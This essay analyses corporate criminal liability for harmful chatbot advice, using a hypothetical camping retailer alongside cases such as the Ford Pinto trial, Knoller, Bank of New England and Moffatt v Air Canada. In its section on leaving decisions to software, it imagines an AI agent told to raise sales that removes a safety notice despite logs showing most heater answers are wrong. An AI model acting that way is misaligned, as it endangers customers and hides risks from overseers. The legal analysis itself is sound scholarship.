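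Other details need fixing. Perrier says the pipeline must be cheap "and/or" reliable, but a cheap test with unreliable results doesn't confirm anything. The error formula assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, and Perrier recommends measuring the combined error where they aren't. The formula also doesn't directly subtract the mistakes that the checking step catches. If a model's drafts are wrong 10% of the time and a checker with a 5% error rate reviews them, the calculated error rises to 14.5%. The company therefore gets a better score by not checking, unless it measures the drafts' error rate again after the check.

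In another of Perrier's examples, a medical device maker's monitor finds a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the limit. Perrier says the resulting low score means the device isn't safe. But the score measures the quality of the monitoring, so a fast and accurate monitor should score highly whatever failure rate it finds.

The proposal is still useful as a guide to evidence. Husak and Callender would call people willfully ignorant only if they passed up a quick, ordinary and reliable way to check, and Perrier's score roughly measures how available such a check was. If the retailer's manager says that testing was impractical, the prosecutor can reply that it would have taken two hours. A court would need to calculate the score as of the day before she removed the safeguard. Removing a monitor leaves the company with fewer pipelines, so the conduct being prosecuted may itself lower the score.

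### Recklessness and the Pinto

A prosecutor who can't prove that the company believed a fact was highly probable, or that it tried to avoid learning the truth, can try to prove recklessness. Recklessness requires neither, but *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, the Pinto trial, shows how hard it can be to prove against a manufacturer.

On August 10, 1978, a van hit the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto on an Indiana highway. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured, and the fire killed the three teenagers inside. According to Time's *For Ford, for Petersen—and for victory in a Pinto trial*, Ford had decided two months earlier to recall Pintos and repair their tanks, but the victims didn't know about the recall. The prosecutor argued that Ford had known the tanks were likely to rupture, had rejected a $6.65 part that would have helped protect them after comparing costs and benefits, and then hadn't tried hard enough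 to warn owners.

The jury saw only part of his evidence because the judge admitted only material about 1973 Pintos. That ruling, which even Epstein called questionable, kept out Ford's own tests of earlier Pintos. An AI company that updates its model every few weeks could likewise argue that last month's alarming results concern a different product. A prosecutor would then need tests of the version that gave the harmful answer, or an expert who could explain why the earlier results still applied.

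The judge also limited the recklessness question to whether Ford had been too slow with the recall in the 41 days before the crash, according to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017). For the retailer, the equivalent question would be how quickly it restored the notice once it learned that answers about heaters were wrong. The jury acquitted Ford after 25 hours of deliberation. Jurors later said they thought the company had been negligent but not guilty under Indiana's homicide statute.

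Epstein's main objection to the prosecution was that it punished Ford for doing what civil courts told it to do. He discusses the allegation that Ford refused to put a $10 part in 20 million vehicles to prevent about 180 deaths and a similar number of injuries. Under the civil rules, he writes, Ford was right if those deaths and injuries were worth less than $200 million, or about $1.1 million for each pair of one death and one injury. He argues that even if Ford got this calculation wrong, an honest mistake shouldn't be a crime. In his view, the prosecution had to show that Ford's own people believed the car was unreasonably unsafe.

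That is more than recklessness usually requires. Under the Model Penal Code, the defendant has to be aware of the risk, but the jury decides whether taking it was a gross deviation from proper conduct. If executives were judged by their own view of what was reasonable, the most callous would be the hardest to convict. Epstein does, however, identify an awkward incentive for companies to avoid estimating how many people a change will hurt. A careful estimate creates evidence that the company was aware of the risk, and without one the company may be merely negligent.

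### The dogs in the hallway

Marjorie Knoller, a San Francisco lawyer, and her husband kept two very large dogs in their sixth-floor apartment. In January 2001 one of them, Bane, got away from her in the hallway and killed a neighbor, Diane Whipple. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder based on "implied malice", which doesn't require an intent to kill but is more serious than ordinary recklessness.

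Knoller had received many warnings. *People v. Knoller* (Supreme Court of California, 2007) recounts that a veterinarian had written to her that the dogs had no training and "would be a liability in any household". In about 30 incidents, the dogs had threatened people or other dogs or been out of control. Two people had told her husband to use a muzzle, which is a clear example of a blocking safeguard. She had admitted in a letter that she wasn't strong enough to handle Bane.

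The trial judge threw out the murder conviction and ordered a new trial on that charge because he thought Knoller had to know that someone would very probably die. She had testified that she had "no idea" Bane would do such a thing, and he believed her on that point. An appeals court held that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The state's highest court rejected both standards and held that Knoller had to be aware that she was endangering someone's *life*, but did not have to think that a death was probable.

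The case went back to the trial court, where another judge listed some of the incidents, quoted from the veterinarian's letter and reinstated the murder conviction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict reinstated in fatal dog attack*. Fox News' *Appeals court upholds second-degree murder conviction in San Francisco dog mauling case* reported that an appeals court unanimously upheld the conviction. Knoller was sentenced to 15 years to life.

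This standard could apply to a manager who falls outside the *Global-Tech* test. If she read reports that the chatbot was telling people to run gas heaters in closed vans, she could be aware that it endangered lives even if she thought any given customer would almost certainly be unharmed. The standard wouldn't apply to a chatbot that only gets the return policy wrong, because that doesn't endanger lives. It also depends on warnings, and a manager who turned off the monitor in its first week would have had far fewer than Knoller did.

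A murder charge against such a manager still seems unlikely. Knoller took an unmuzzled dog she couldn't control through a building where she was likely to meet people, and it attacked someone in front of her. A manager who changes a setting is far removed from the van, and the warnings in her files may concern other questions or an earlier model, whereas Knoller's warnings were all about the same two dogs.

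### The manager's defenses

She might first say that she had a business reason. Even in the Ninth Circuit, where an innocent motive doesn't excuse deliberately avoiding the truth, the reason can help show that she wasn't avoiding it. If she replaced an expensive monitor with a cheaper one that checked the same answers, it would be hard to argue that she wanted not to know. On a charge of recklessness, the reason also bears on whether the risk was justified. For example, disabling a refusal rule that blocked hundreds of harmless questions for every dangerous one would have helped customers. The defense would fail if, as at U.S. Bank, the recorded reason wasn't the real one.

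A sincere belief that the chatbot was safe is a better defense, because it contradicts the first requirement of *Global-Tech*. She can't have thought that the heater advice was very probably wrong if she honestly thought it was right. Epstein gave weight to Ford's engineers letting their own families use the cars, and a manager who had relied on the chatbot for her own camping trips could make a similar point. But jurors don't have to accept what she says about her beliefs, and they would compare it with what she had read. A sincere belief also isn't always a defense to recklessness. Knoller may honestly have thought that Bane would never kill anyone, but a court still found that she had acted with conscious disregard for human life.

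She could also point to the safeguards she left in place. If she had good reason to trust them, she may not have thought wrong answers were likely to reach customers. Suppose the retailer had two filters, each of which missed 10% of dangerous answers. If their errors were independent, only 1% got past both, and removing one filter would let through ten times as many. If both missed the same answers, removing one would change nothing. The strength of this defense therefore depends on whether she had tested the filters together and whether the remaining safeguard worked. Uber, for example, relied on a human driver but rarely watched the videos that would have shown whether the driver was looking at the road.

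The last defense is that the safeguard wouldn't have prevented the harm. Ford used a version of it in the Pinto trial. The prosecutor said the impact speed was no more than 35 mph, at which a fuel tank shouldn't rupture. Two witnesses for Ford testified that the driver had told them before she died that her car was standing still. That put the impact at about 50 mph, which Ford argued no subcompact could have withstood.

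The retailer could test this by asking the same version of the chatbot the customer's question many times with the notice turned back on. Suppose the notice appeared in 80% of the trials and, based on research, half of customers would check the manual after seeing it. The notice would then have had only a 40% chance of saving this customer, which is too low even for a civil claim that must show causation to be more likely than not. Safeguards that block answers are easier to judge, because a chatbot that refuses to answer gives the customer no wrong answer to follow.

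The defense doesn't work against some charges. The invented statute punishes false safety information even if no one gets hurt, just as the Bank Secrecy Act punishes a bank for inadequate monitoring without proof of what better monitoring would have stopped.

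## When knowledge is spread across a company

In most companies, no single manager runs the chatbot. Suppose three teams at the camping retailer share the work, and the invented statute covers only false safety information given without a warning. Each team knows some of the facts and has guessed the rest.

| Team | What it knows | What it wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | When the system marks a heater answer as doubtful, the answer is wrong 60% of the time | Customers still see the notice |
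| Product | The notice is gone | It used to appear mostly on right answers |
| Support | Nine customers have complained about dangerous heater advice | Those customers ignored the notice |

The customer in the van then gets one of the doubtful answers. Nobody had read all three teams' files. Anyone who had would have known that such an answer was probably wrong and carried no warning.

### One guilty employee

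Lawyers long doubted that a company could commit a crime. Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of Great Britain, complained that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned". *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) describes how American courts overcame this problem by borrowing respondeat superior from civil law. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for paying illegal rebates to shippers. The justices saw "every reason in public policy" to fine a company for "the knowledge and intent of its agents".

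Under this rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This holds even if the employee is very junior or the company had forbidden the conduct. In one case that Diamantis criticizes, a lobbyist defrauded his own employer, Sun-Diamond Growers of California, to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. An appeals court upheld charges against Sun-Diamond, although the company looked "more like a victim than a perpetrator".

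Almost any employee's crime can make the company guilty, but that employee must have the whole guilty state of mind. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that prosecutors must prove that at least one individual satisfied every element of the crime. Nobody at the retailer did, so the retailer isn't guilty. It probably would be if the product manager who removed the notice had opened the testing team's report.

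### The bank and the good customer

The case usually cited for adding up what employees know is *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. Federal regulations required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within 15 days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer, made 31 withdrawals above that amount at one branch. Each time, he made out two to four checks to cash, each for less than $10,000, and handed them together to a single teller, who gave him the money all at once. The bank filed no reports on them until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

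The bank argued that several small checks did not make one large transaction. The court rejected this fairly easily, because the regulations applied to the cash that changed hands, not the checks. The bank's state of mind was a harder question. Failing to report was a crime only if the bank did it willfully, so prosecutors had to prove that it knew about the reporting duty and intended to violate it.

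The trial judge told the jurors they could find that the bank knew it had to report withdrawals made with multiple checks if one employee knew this. They could also find it if several employees each knew part of the requirement, in which case "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court called the instruction "entirely appropriate". The judges reasoned that large companies divide work into small pieces, and that a company can't plead innocence by arguing that no one employee had all the information.

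The trial judge dealt with willfulness separately. The jurors could not find it simply by adding up what innocent employees knew. They had to find either that an employee willfully failed to file a report or that the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". To judge indifference, they were to consider how the bank had taught its staff the law, checked compliance and responded to warnings.

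There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable but on one occasion chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". Employees speculated that he was a bookie. A May 1983 memo had required all branch managers and head tellers to report transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. On August 7, 1984, the branch learned that McDonough was under investigation and that his withdrawals were reportable. It still had time to report his latest withdrawal, made on July 31, but did not do so.

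The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted Murphy and another head teller of helping it. McDonough went free as well.

Nyquist and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, think the court's decision rested on Murphy's intent and that adding up employees' knowledge made little difference. Their reading is only partly convincing, because the testimony about Murphy's choice concerned one occasion and there were 31 convictions. The court also held that jurors could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. But indifference might no longer be enough for a criminal conviction under this statute, because the Supreme Court later held in *Ratzlaf* that a willful violation requires knowledge that the conduct is unlawful.

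### Adding up what the retailer knew

Under the Bank of New England instruction, the retailer knew everything its three teams knew. It knew that doubtful heater answers were usually wrong, that customers got them without a notice, and that some customers had complained.

Even then, someone has to put the facts together. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, gives the example of a person who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and is asked whether that makes five dollars. The person has all the information needed to answer but doesn't know that the total is $4.94 until they add the amounts. *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, a commentary on the doctrine, points out that courts applying it attribute to a company both what its employees know and the conclusions that follow from that knowledge. An infinite number of conclusions follow from any set of facts, so without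 some limit the company would be "logically omniscient". The retailer's case is about as easy as these cases get, because the conclusion follows from two short sentences. A court should be much slower to say that the retailer knew about a pattern that an analyst could find only by merging a year of chat logs with the returns database.

Adding up what each team knew can't prove that the retailer intended to mislead anyone. The product team thought the notice was useless and removed it to raise sales. The testing team would have objected if anyone had told it about the removal.

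Combining what different employees knew and did can't prove willful blindness either, because nobody at the retailer meets both parts of the *Global-Tech* test. The testers had grounds for the required belief, but the product team removed the notice. Removing it would count as avoidance only if the product team had suspected something, and it hadn't. Combining the two groups would therefore treat the company as willfully blind even though neither had avoided learning anything.

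Adding up what different employees knew is still useful to investigators, because it prompts them to ask why the testing report never reached the product team. Perhaps the product manager saw the subject line, "Heater advice mostly wrong", and asked to be taken off the mailing list. She may then be willfully blind herself, which would make the company liable under respondeat superior without combining her knowledge with anyone else's.

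### The limits American courts have set

Science Applications International Corporation advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material and promised it had no conflicts of interest. It was also working for companies involved in a recycling project, and one of its vice presidents sat on the board of a trade association that campaigned for national recycling standards. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil statute that punishes contractors for knowingly making false claims for payment. A jury found against the company, and the trial court tripled the damages and added penalties, bringing the judgment to about $6.5 million.

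In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit threw out the verdict under the False Claims Act and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors to treat employees' knowledge as "one collective pool of information". Under that instruction, the jury could have found that the company acted knowingly even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The appeals judges thought this would turn a communication failure into fraud.

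The judges had to explain why they weren't following the Bank of New England decision. One of their reasons was that intent in that case had depended on specific employees, but this overlooks that the jurors could also find intent from "flagrant organizational indifference". Their better reason was that the False Claims Act defines knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Congress chose that definition to reach "ostrich-like" executives who insulate themselves from their subordinates' false claims. The judges wrote that if a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, that may itself show deliberate ignorance or recklessness. The structure of an AI company that sells to the government could therefore be used as evidence against it.

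The prosecution of the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) raised the question of whether courts can also combine employees' intent. One of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people, and prosecutors charged it with willfully violating pipeline safety rules. According to Nyquist and colleagues, a prosecutor told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could rely on "the actions of all of its employees". PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever combined intent across employees. In 2015 the judge refused, applying a standard that strongly favors prosecutors at that stage. He accepted that employees' knowledge and disregard of a legal duty might together show that the company had violated it willfully.

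Some commentators took this as approval of "collective intent". But at trial the judge told the jurors that PG&E acted willfully only if a particular employee did, and they convicted the company on some of the charges under that stricter instruction. The older cases the judge had relied on in 2015 were also unusual. Nyquist and colleagues note that these cases involved specific regulatory duties, a definition of willfulness that included reckless disregard, and facts that suggested more than an innocent mistake. The camping retailer has no specific duty to monitor its chatbot, so those cases would be of little use against it.

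Prosecutors also charged FedEx, the carrier in Judge Kleinfeld's example, with conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions. In 2016, FedEx objected that the grand jury had received an instruction on collective intent, and the government replied that the instruction covered only knowledge.

The Justice Department has since become less interested in such theories. In December 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche and Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual, though Galeotti allowed for exceptions. This is a policy, not a rule of law, and Nyquist and colleagues warn that the time limit for bringing charges can outlast an administration.

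### Innocent silos and blocked information

The D.C. Circuit was worried about innocent employees who never had a reason to share what they knew. But sometimes managers prevent employees from sharing what they know. Sarch (2024) imagines an oil company that gives a regulator a false report on its emissions, in *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine*. Alice knows that the report can be true only if another claim is true. Betty, on another team, knows that the other claim is false. They never talk, so neither realizes that the report is wrong.

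If the two teams' jobs simply never brought them together, Sarch would not combine their knowledge. In another version, the teams normally work together and often find costly legal problems. Managers move them to separate buildings, give one of them a big new assignment and send out confusing instructions for finding data, hoping for plausible deniability. But the managers suspect nothing about this particular report, so the rule on willful blindness, which requires a belief about a particular fact, does not cover them.

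Sarch would fill this gap by treating the company as knowing a fact that no individual knew, if two conditions are met. First, employees must have culpably interfered with a flow of information that could otherwise have led the right people to learn the fact. Second, the interference must make the company as culpable as if one of them had known it. Only the company would be liable on this basis.

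Suppose the retailer's head of operations is annoyed that tests delayed two launches last year, so she stops sending test reports to product managers. She has no suspicions about heaters. Under Sarch's rule, the retailer might still count as knowing what the product team would have learned from the reports. The retailer would not count as knowing this if she had restricted the reports because they contained customers' private messages.

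The difference lies entirely in the manager's reasons, which is a weakness of the proposal. Sarch opposes making managers personally liable for this kind of interference, partly because courts would have to investigate why each manager did it, which would make it hard to tell in advance what is criminal. His own rule needs much the same investigation, since the interference has to be culpable. Under his rule, though, a mistake would cost the company money rather than send a manager to prison.

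Another proposal depends less on motives. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay drawing on research into how large organizations regulate themselves, would let jurors combine employees' knowledge when a company's internal controls have become too weak to do what the law requires. This approach fits U.S. Bank well because the bank limited its alerts to what its staff could handle. It fits the retailer only if some law requires controls on a chatbot.

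### England and Australia

English courts have traditionally been much stricter about whose knowledge counts. Under the "identification doctrine", a company commits a crime that requires a guilty mind only if its "directing mind and will", someone senior enough for the law to treat them as the company, had that state of mind. In *Tesco v Nattrass*, Lord Reid thought the directing mind was normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. According to Sarch, a later case against Barclays showed that even a chief executive may not qualify if the full board had to approve the transaction.

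One of the rule's worst failures came after a ferry left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The ferry company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but the manslaughter case against it failed because no individual had been grossly negligent. Diamantis uses the case to criticize respondeat superior, although the English rule applied in it was narrower.

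The *Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper* (2022) from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, discussed how narrow the doctrine was and considered extending it to senior managers. Parliament made that extension for fraud and other economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force throughout the United Kingdom since June 29, 2026, replaced that provision and covers all offenses.

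If a senior manager commits an offense while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company now commits it too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organizing all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The manager needs authority only to do that type of act, not to commit a crime, according to the official notes to the bill, quoted in the law firm Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers*. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) points out that reasonable procedures to prevent the offense are not a defense for the company.

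Suppose the retailer's head of customer service removed the notice, knowing that doubtful answers about heaters were usually wrong. If the invented statute applied in England, she could make the retailer guilty, as long as customer service is a substantial part of its activities. A junior engineer with the same knowledge could make the retailer guilty in the United States but not in England.

Section 250 doesn't help with the three teams, because no senior manager committed an offense. Sarch made this objection to the 2023 provision, and it applies equally to the new one. The best way around it is the crime of encouraging or assisting offenses in the Serious Crime Act 2007. A manager who blocks information and vaguely expects frauds to follow may be guilty of that crime. But Sarch describes another manager, Sam, who expects employees to make false statements but to believe them. Someone who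 makes a false statement with no idea that it might be false doesn't commit fraud, so Sam doesn't believe that anyone will commit an offense. His more careful planning therefore probably lets both him and his company escape liability.

Sarch suggested that judges willing to give weight to Parliament's wider aims could read a narrow form of collective knowledge into the 2023 provision. That argument would now have to hold for section 250, which also applies only if a senior manager "commits an offence".

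Australia's federal Criminal Code doesn't always require a guilty individual. A company can have the intention, knowledge or recklessness that a crime requires if it authorized or permitted the offense. Prosecutors can prove that it did by showing that its "corporate culture" encouraged, tolerated or led to lawbreaking, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices, either across the company or in the part where the offense took place. If the retailer's product managers routinely launched features without reading safety reports, and their bosses praised them for speed, that would be relevant evidence. A prosecutor would still have to connect the habit to the particular offense, because many companies ignore internal reports without committing crimes. The Code expressly lets courts combine the conduct of several employees,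 but only to prove negligence.

### Judging the company as a whole

Diamantis would let jurors decide what a company intended or knew the way they do for a person, by asking which state of mind best explains its actions and the circumstances. He cites research suggesting that people judge groups and individuals through the same psychological mechanisms. Suppose that, within a month, the retailer removed the notice, canceled a test of heater answers and closed nine complaints without replying. Jurors would probably conclude that it didn't want to find out. This approach could therefore establish deliberate avoidance, which adding up what employees knew can't do.

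The inference works for a person because one mind made all three decisions, but at the retailer, three people may have made them for unrelated reasons, such as sales, a sick tester and a backlog. People's natural tendency to see a company as having a mind doesn't make their judgment of it accurate. The inference is more convincing when something links the decisions, such as the policy against budget growth that TD Bank executives applied year after year.

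In his later article, Diamantis deals only with knowledge and tries to find a middle way between two rules that create bad incentives. If one employee must know everything, a company can spread information so thinly that nobody does. If the company automatically knows everything its employees know, prosecutors can charge careless handling of information as a crime that requires knowledge. He proposes a sliding test with two factors, "effort" and "obviousness". Effort is the burden of managing the information properly, which is close to what Perrier's score measures. Obviousness depends on how well similar companies would have done with the same information.

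The retailer does badly on both parts of the test. A half-hour meeting of the three teams would have revealed the problem, and most retailers with those facts would have seen it. The test would be more lenient toward a company that could have found the problem only by combining records from a dozen countries. It would also give companies less reason to keep teams apart, because they could no longer count on their employees' separate ignorance as a defense.

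But asking what similar companies would have noticed sounds a lot like the negligence test, which asks what a reasonable company would have noticed. The D.C. Circuit objected to the collective knowledge instruction for a similar reason, that jurors might find that a company knew something because it *should* have realized it. The comparison could also be too lenient when a whole industry shares a bad practice. If most companies with chatbots keep their testers away from their complaints departments, a retailer that does the same will look normal. And a company deciding how much to spend on sharing information would struggle to predict where on a sliding scale a jury would later put it. The test therefore seems better suited to setting civil penalties than to deciding whether a company is guilty of a crime that requires knowledge.

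## Leaving decisions to software

The camping retailer's three teams were made up of people, so a prosecutor could ask what each of them knew. Suppose instead that the retailer has an AI agent run its chat window and tells it to raise sales. The agent tries different layouts, finds that customers who see the notice "I am not sure about this" buy less, and removes the notice. Its log includes a check against the product manuals, in which 60% of the uncertain answers about heaters were wrong. No employee reads the log or realizes that the notice is gone.

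Respondeat superior makes the retailer liable for its employees' crimes, but no employee has committed one. Older rules about delegating work are a natural place to look for an answer on the retailer's liability.

### The café owner and his manager

Under England's delegation principle, a license holder who hands over the running of a business can be guilty of an offense that the manager commits, even if the offense requires knowledge and the license holder had none. The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010) illustrates this with *Allen v Whitehead* (1930). A café owner told his manager not to let prostitutes gather in the café, but the manager ignored the instruction. An 1839 statute made it an offense to "knowingly permit or suffer" such gatherings, and the owner was guilty because the manager's knowledge counted as his.

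Without a rule like this, license holders could escape their duties by delegating them to other people. The Law Commission accepted this reason for the rule but thought it wrong to convict someone of knowingly permitting what he had forbidden.

Judges have kept the principle narrow. In *Vane v Yiannopoullos* (1964), a restaurant's license allowed it to serve alcohol only with meals, but a waitress served drinks to two youths who hadn't ordered food while the license holder was on another floor. The House of Lords held that he was not guilty because he was still running the restaurant himself. A later judge, quoted by the legal research service Alexi, explained that a license holder in control of the business isn't responsible for what an employee does "behind his back and against his orders".

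*St Regis Paper Company Ltd v R* (2011) shows how little use the principle is against a larger company. A technical manager falsified records of a paper mill's discharges into a river, and a jury convicted both him and the company. The Court of Appeal quashed the company's convictions because the manager reported to a chain of superiors, and his duty to submit records was "miles away" from the kind of delegation that the licensing cases required. The judges thought courts were unlikely to extend the principle beyond those cases.

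Software can't take the manager's place under the delegation principle, which makes a landlord liable for an offense that somebody else committed knowingly. Suppose a pub landlord leaves the bar to self-service taps, with a camera that estimates each customer's age. Nobody supervises the taps, so the landlord has handed over more control than the paper company did. But the camera can't commit an offense, even if it records an estimated age of 15, so nobody else's guilty knowledge can be attributed to the landlord.

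The Law Commission asked whether to replace the delegation principle with an offense of failing to prevent the delegate's crime. That offense would leave the same gap for software, because it still requires a delegate who can commit a crime. Legislators can avoid the problem by creating offenses that do not require a guilty state of mind. The paper company, for example, had pleaded guilty to 14 strict liability offenses of breaching its permit, and nobody had to decide whose state of mind counted as the company's.

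### Acting through someone innocent

A poisoner who gets an unsuspecting nurse to give a patient a fatal dose is guilty of murder, just as if he had given it himself. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent. Courts treat her act as his, but she has no guilty mind to attribute to him, so he must have one himself to be guilty.

This rule covers helpers who are innocent, so it suits software better than the delegation principle. If the retailer's manager knows that gas heaters are deadly in closed vans and instructs the chatbot to say they are safe, the false answers count as her own under the rule. A court might not need the rule, since it could treat the chatbot as a tool, like a recorded message.

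For the manager who only told an agent to raise sales, innocent agency might make the removal of the notice her act, but it can't give her knowledge about heaters. Willful blindness could. Suppose the agent's weekly summaries suggested that most doubtful heater answers were wrong, and she believed them but canceled the summaries so that nobody would confirm it. She might then be treated as having given the false answers, under innocent agency, and as having known they were false, under willful blindness.

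Liability is harder to assign when the software recruits people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. One task was to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of a club in Barcelona. If the item were a sealed package of drugs, the courier might be an innocent agent, unaware of the crime, or might be willfully blind if the fee was suspiciously large. The software has no guilty mind in law, and the user may have asked only for something legal. If the courier is also innocent, it is possible that nobody has committed a crime.

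Krook proposes closing this gap with strict liability for users and hired helpers where a risk is common knowledge, and with an offense of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails. Strict liability seems harsh on somebody who delivers a package for a small fee. The guardrail offense is more promising, because a prosecutor could prove it by showing that someone chose to remove the protection, without showing that anyone knew what harm would follow. But the proposed offense is aimed at users, and would need redrafting to cover a company that disables its own safeguards.

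### Treating servers as part of the company's mind

Diamantis, whose test of "effort" and "obviousness" would help decide what a company knows, proposed a more ambitious answer to automation in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He argues that the law equates a company's misconduct with that of its employees, but algorithms increasingly decide who gets a loan, what price to charge and when to trade stock. As companies replace employees with algorithms, they will become harder to hold liable for the same harms.

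Diamantis's remedy draws on the "extended mind thesis" in philosophy, which holds that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists thought, such as a calculator or a card file of phone numbers. Somebody who can look up a client's number in seconds is in much the same position as somebody who has memorized it. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* quotes his conclusion that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide. Perrier builds on the same idea to score how easily a company could have found something out.

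On this view, the retailer might know that its doubtful heater answers were usually wrong, since that result was in its agent's log. This would fill the gap left by respondeat superior, but it would also give companies a reason to turn off the monitors and logs that the law should encourage them to keep. A competitor that kept no log would have less information on its servers and so would "know" less. Prosecutors would need willful blindness to hold the competitor liable, and that would again depend on what some person believed and did.

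The word "sufficiently" may be meant to limit the idea. A card file in a locked attic doesn't assist thought the way one on a desk does, and a log that no employee or program ever consults is more like the one in the attic. The retailer's log falls in between, because the agent used its sales results to choose a layout but did nothing with its heater results.

Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, later proposed that a company with substantial control over an algorithm and substantial benefits from it should answer for the harm it causes as if the algorithm were a human employee. The retailer's agent easily meets both conditions. This approach works well where a court can judge conduct without examining state of mind, as in a negligence case. For a crime that requires knowledge, the court would still have to decide what the imaginary employee knew.

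### What a system's logs can prove

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, try to avoid giving software a mind. They propose a "permeable legal fiction" that would let courts examine how an AI system works to find out what the people behind it intended, foresaw and failed to do. They would look at three features of the system and map how people and software contributed to the harm, so that a court could divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

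The goals given to a system are evidence of intent. Rewarding a system for getting around copyright protection would suggest that its designer intended infringement, while an instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might suggest recklessness or negligence. A manager's instruction to "raise sales" is weaker evidence than either, but it would be much stronger if the manager had added "and remove any warnings that get in the way".

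The system's safety design is evidence of whether the company took reasonable care. Mukherjee and Chang use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the notice costs the retailer $3,000 a month in lost sales and reduces the monthly chance of a $5 million injury by one in a thousand. The notice prevents $5,000 of expected harm a month, so removing it is careless.

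The third feature, the system's predictions, matters most for knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang argue that confidence scores and logged warnings can show what a reasonable company with the same system would have foreseen. They compare a developer to a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect, and cite a 1932 case about tugboats that had no radios to receive storm warnings. They say a developer that ignores its own logs is arguably worse than the tugboat owners, because it already has the warning.

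They go further with what they call "embedded knowledge", meaning what a model has absorbed from its training data. In their view, a developer that trains a model on text describing a risk can't later claim ignorance of that risk, though they concede that courts have yet to work out how far this goes. It can't go very far, because a large model's training data can include much of the public internet. The developer would then "know" almost every published danger, along with many published mistakes, even though having a text doesn't mean knowing what it says.

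Logs are better evidence because they can concern a particular answer or kind of question. But information in a computer still isn't awareness. Mukherjee and Chang's own example is a driverless car operated by the company Cruise, which dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it after a collision in October 2023. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and carried out a routine maneuver to pull over. Since even the software didn't detect that someone was under the car, it would be odd to say that Cruise knew.

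Mukherjee and Chang would probably reply that they are describing *constructive* knowledge, meaning what the company should have known. That is a fair answer in a negligence case, but not for willful blindness or a crime that requires actual knowledge. The retailer's log shows that the truth was easy to find, but a prosecutor would also need evidence that somebody suspected what the log contained and avoided looking.

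The argument about intent has weaker support because it relies heavily on *Bank of New England*, which let jurors combine what employees knew but not infer willfulness from that combined knowledge alone. A goal that a manager typed into a system is already good evidence of what she wanted, so a court can use it without a new legal fiction.

### "The AI did it"

Companies have also tried to use automation as a defense. In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterward. The airline refused the discount because its policy required travelers to request it before flying.

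Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, quotes the tribunal as saying that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it found "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" come from the tribunal's summary of the argument, though news reports often attribute them to the airline.

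Air Canada also said that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The tribunal thought it was reasonable for him to rely on the chatbot's answer, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the tribunal said it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

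The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt didn't have to prove that anyone at Air Canada knew the answer was wrong. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would help the customer in the van, who also relied on a chatbot's answer about the company's own business.

California has since ruled out the defense by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to lawsuits against defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, "it shall not be a defense" that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

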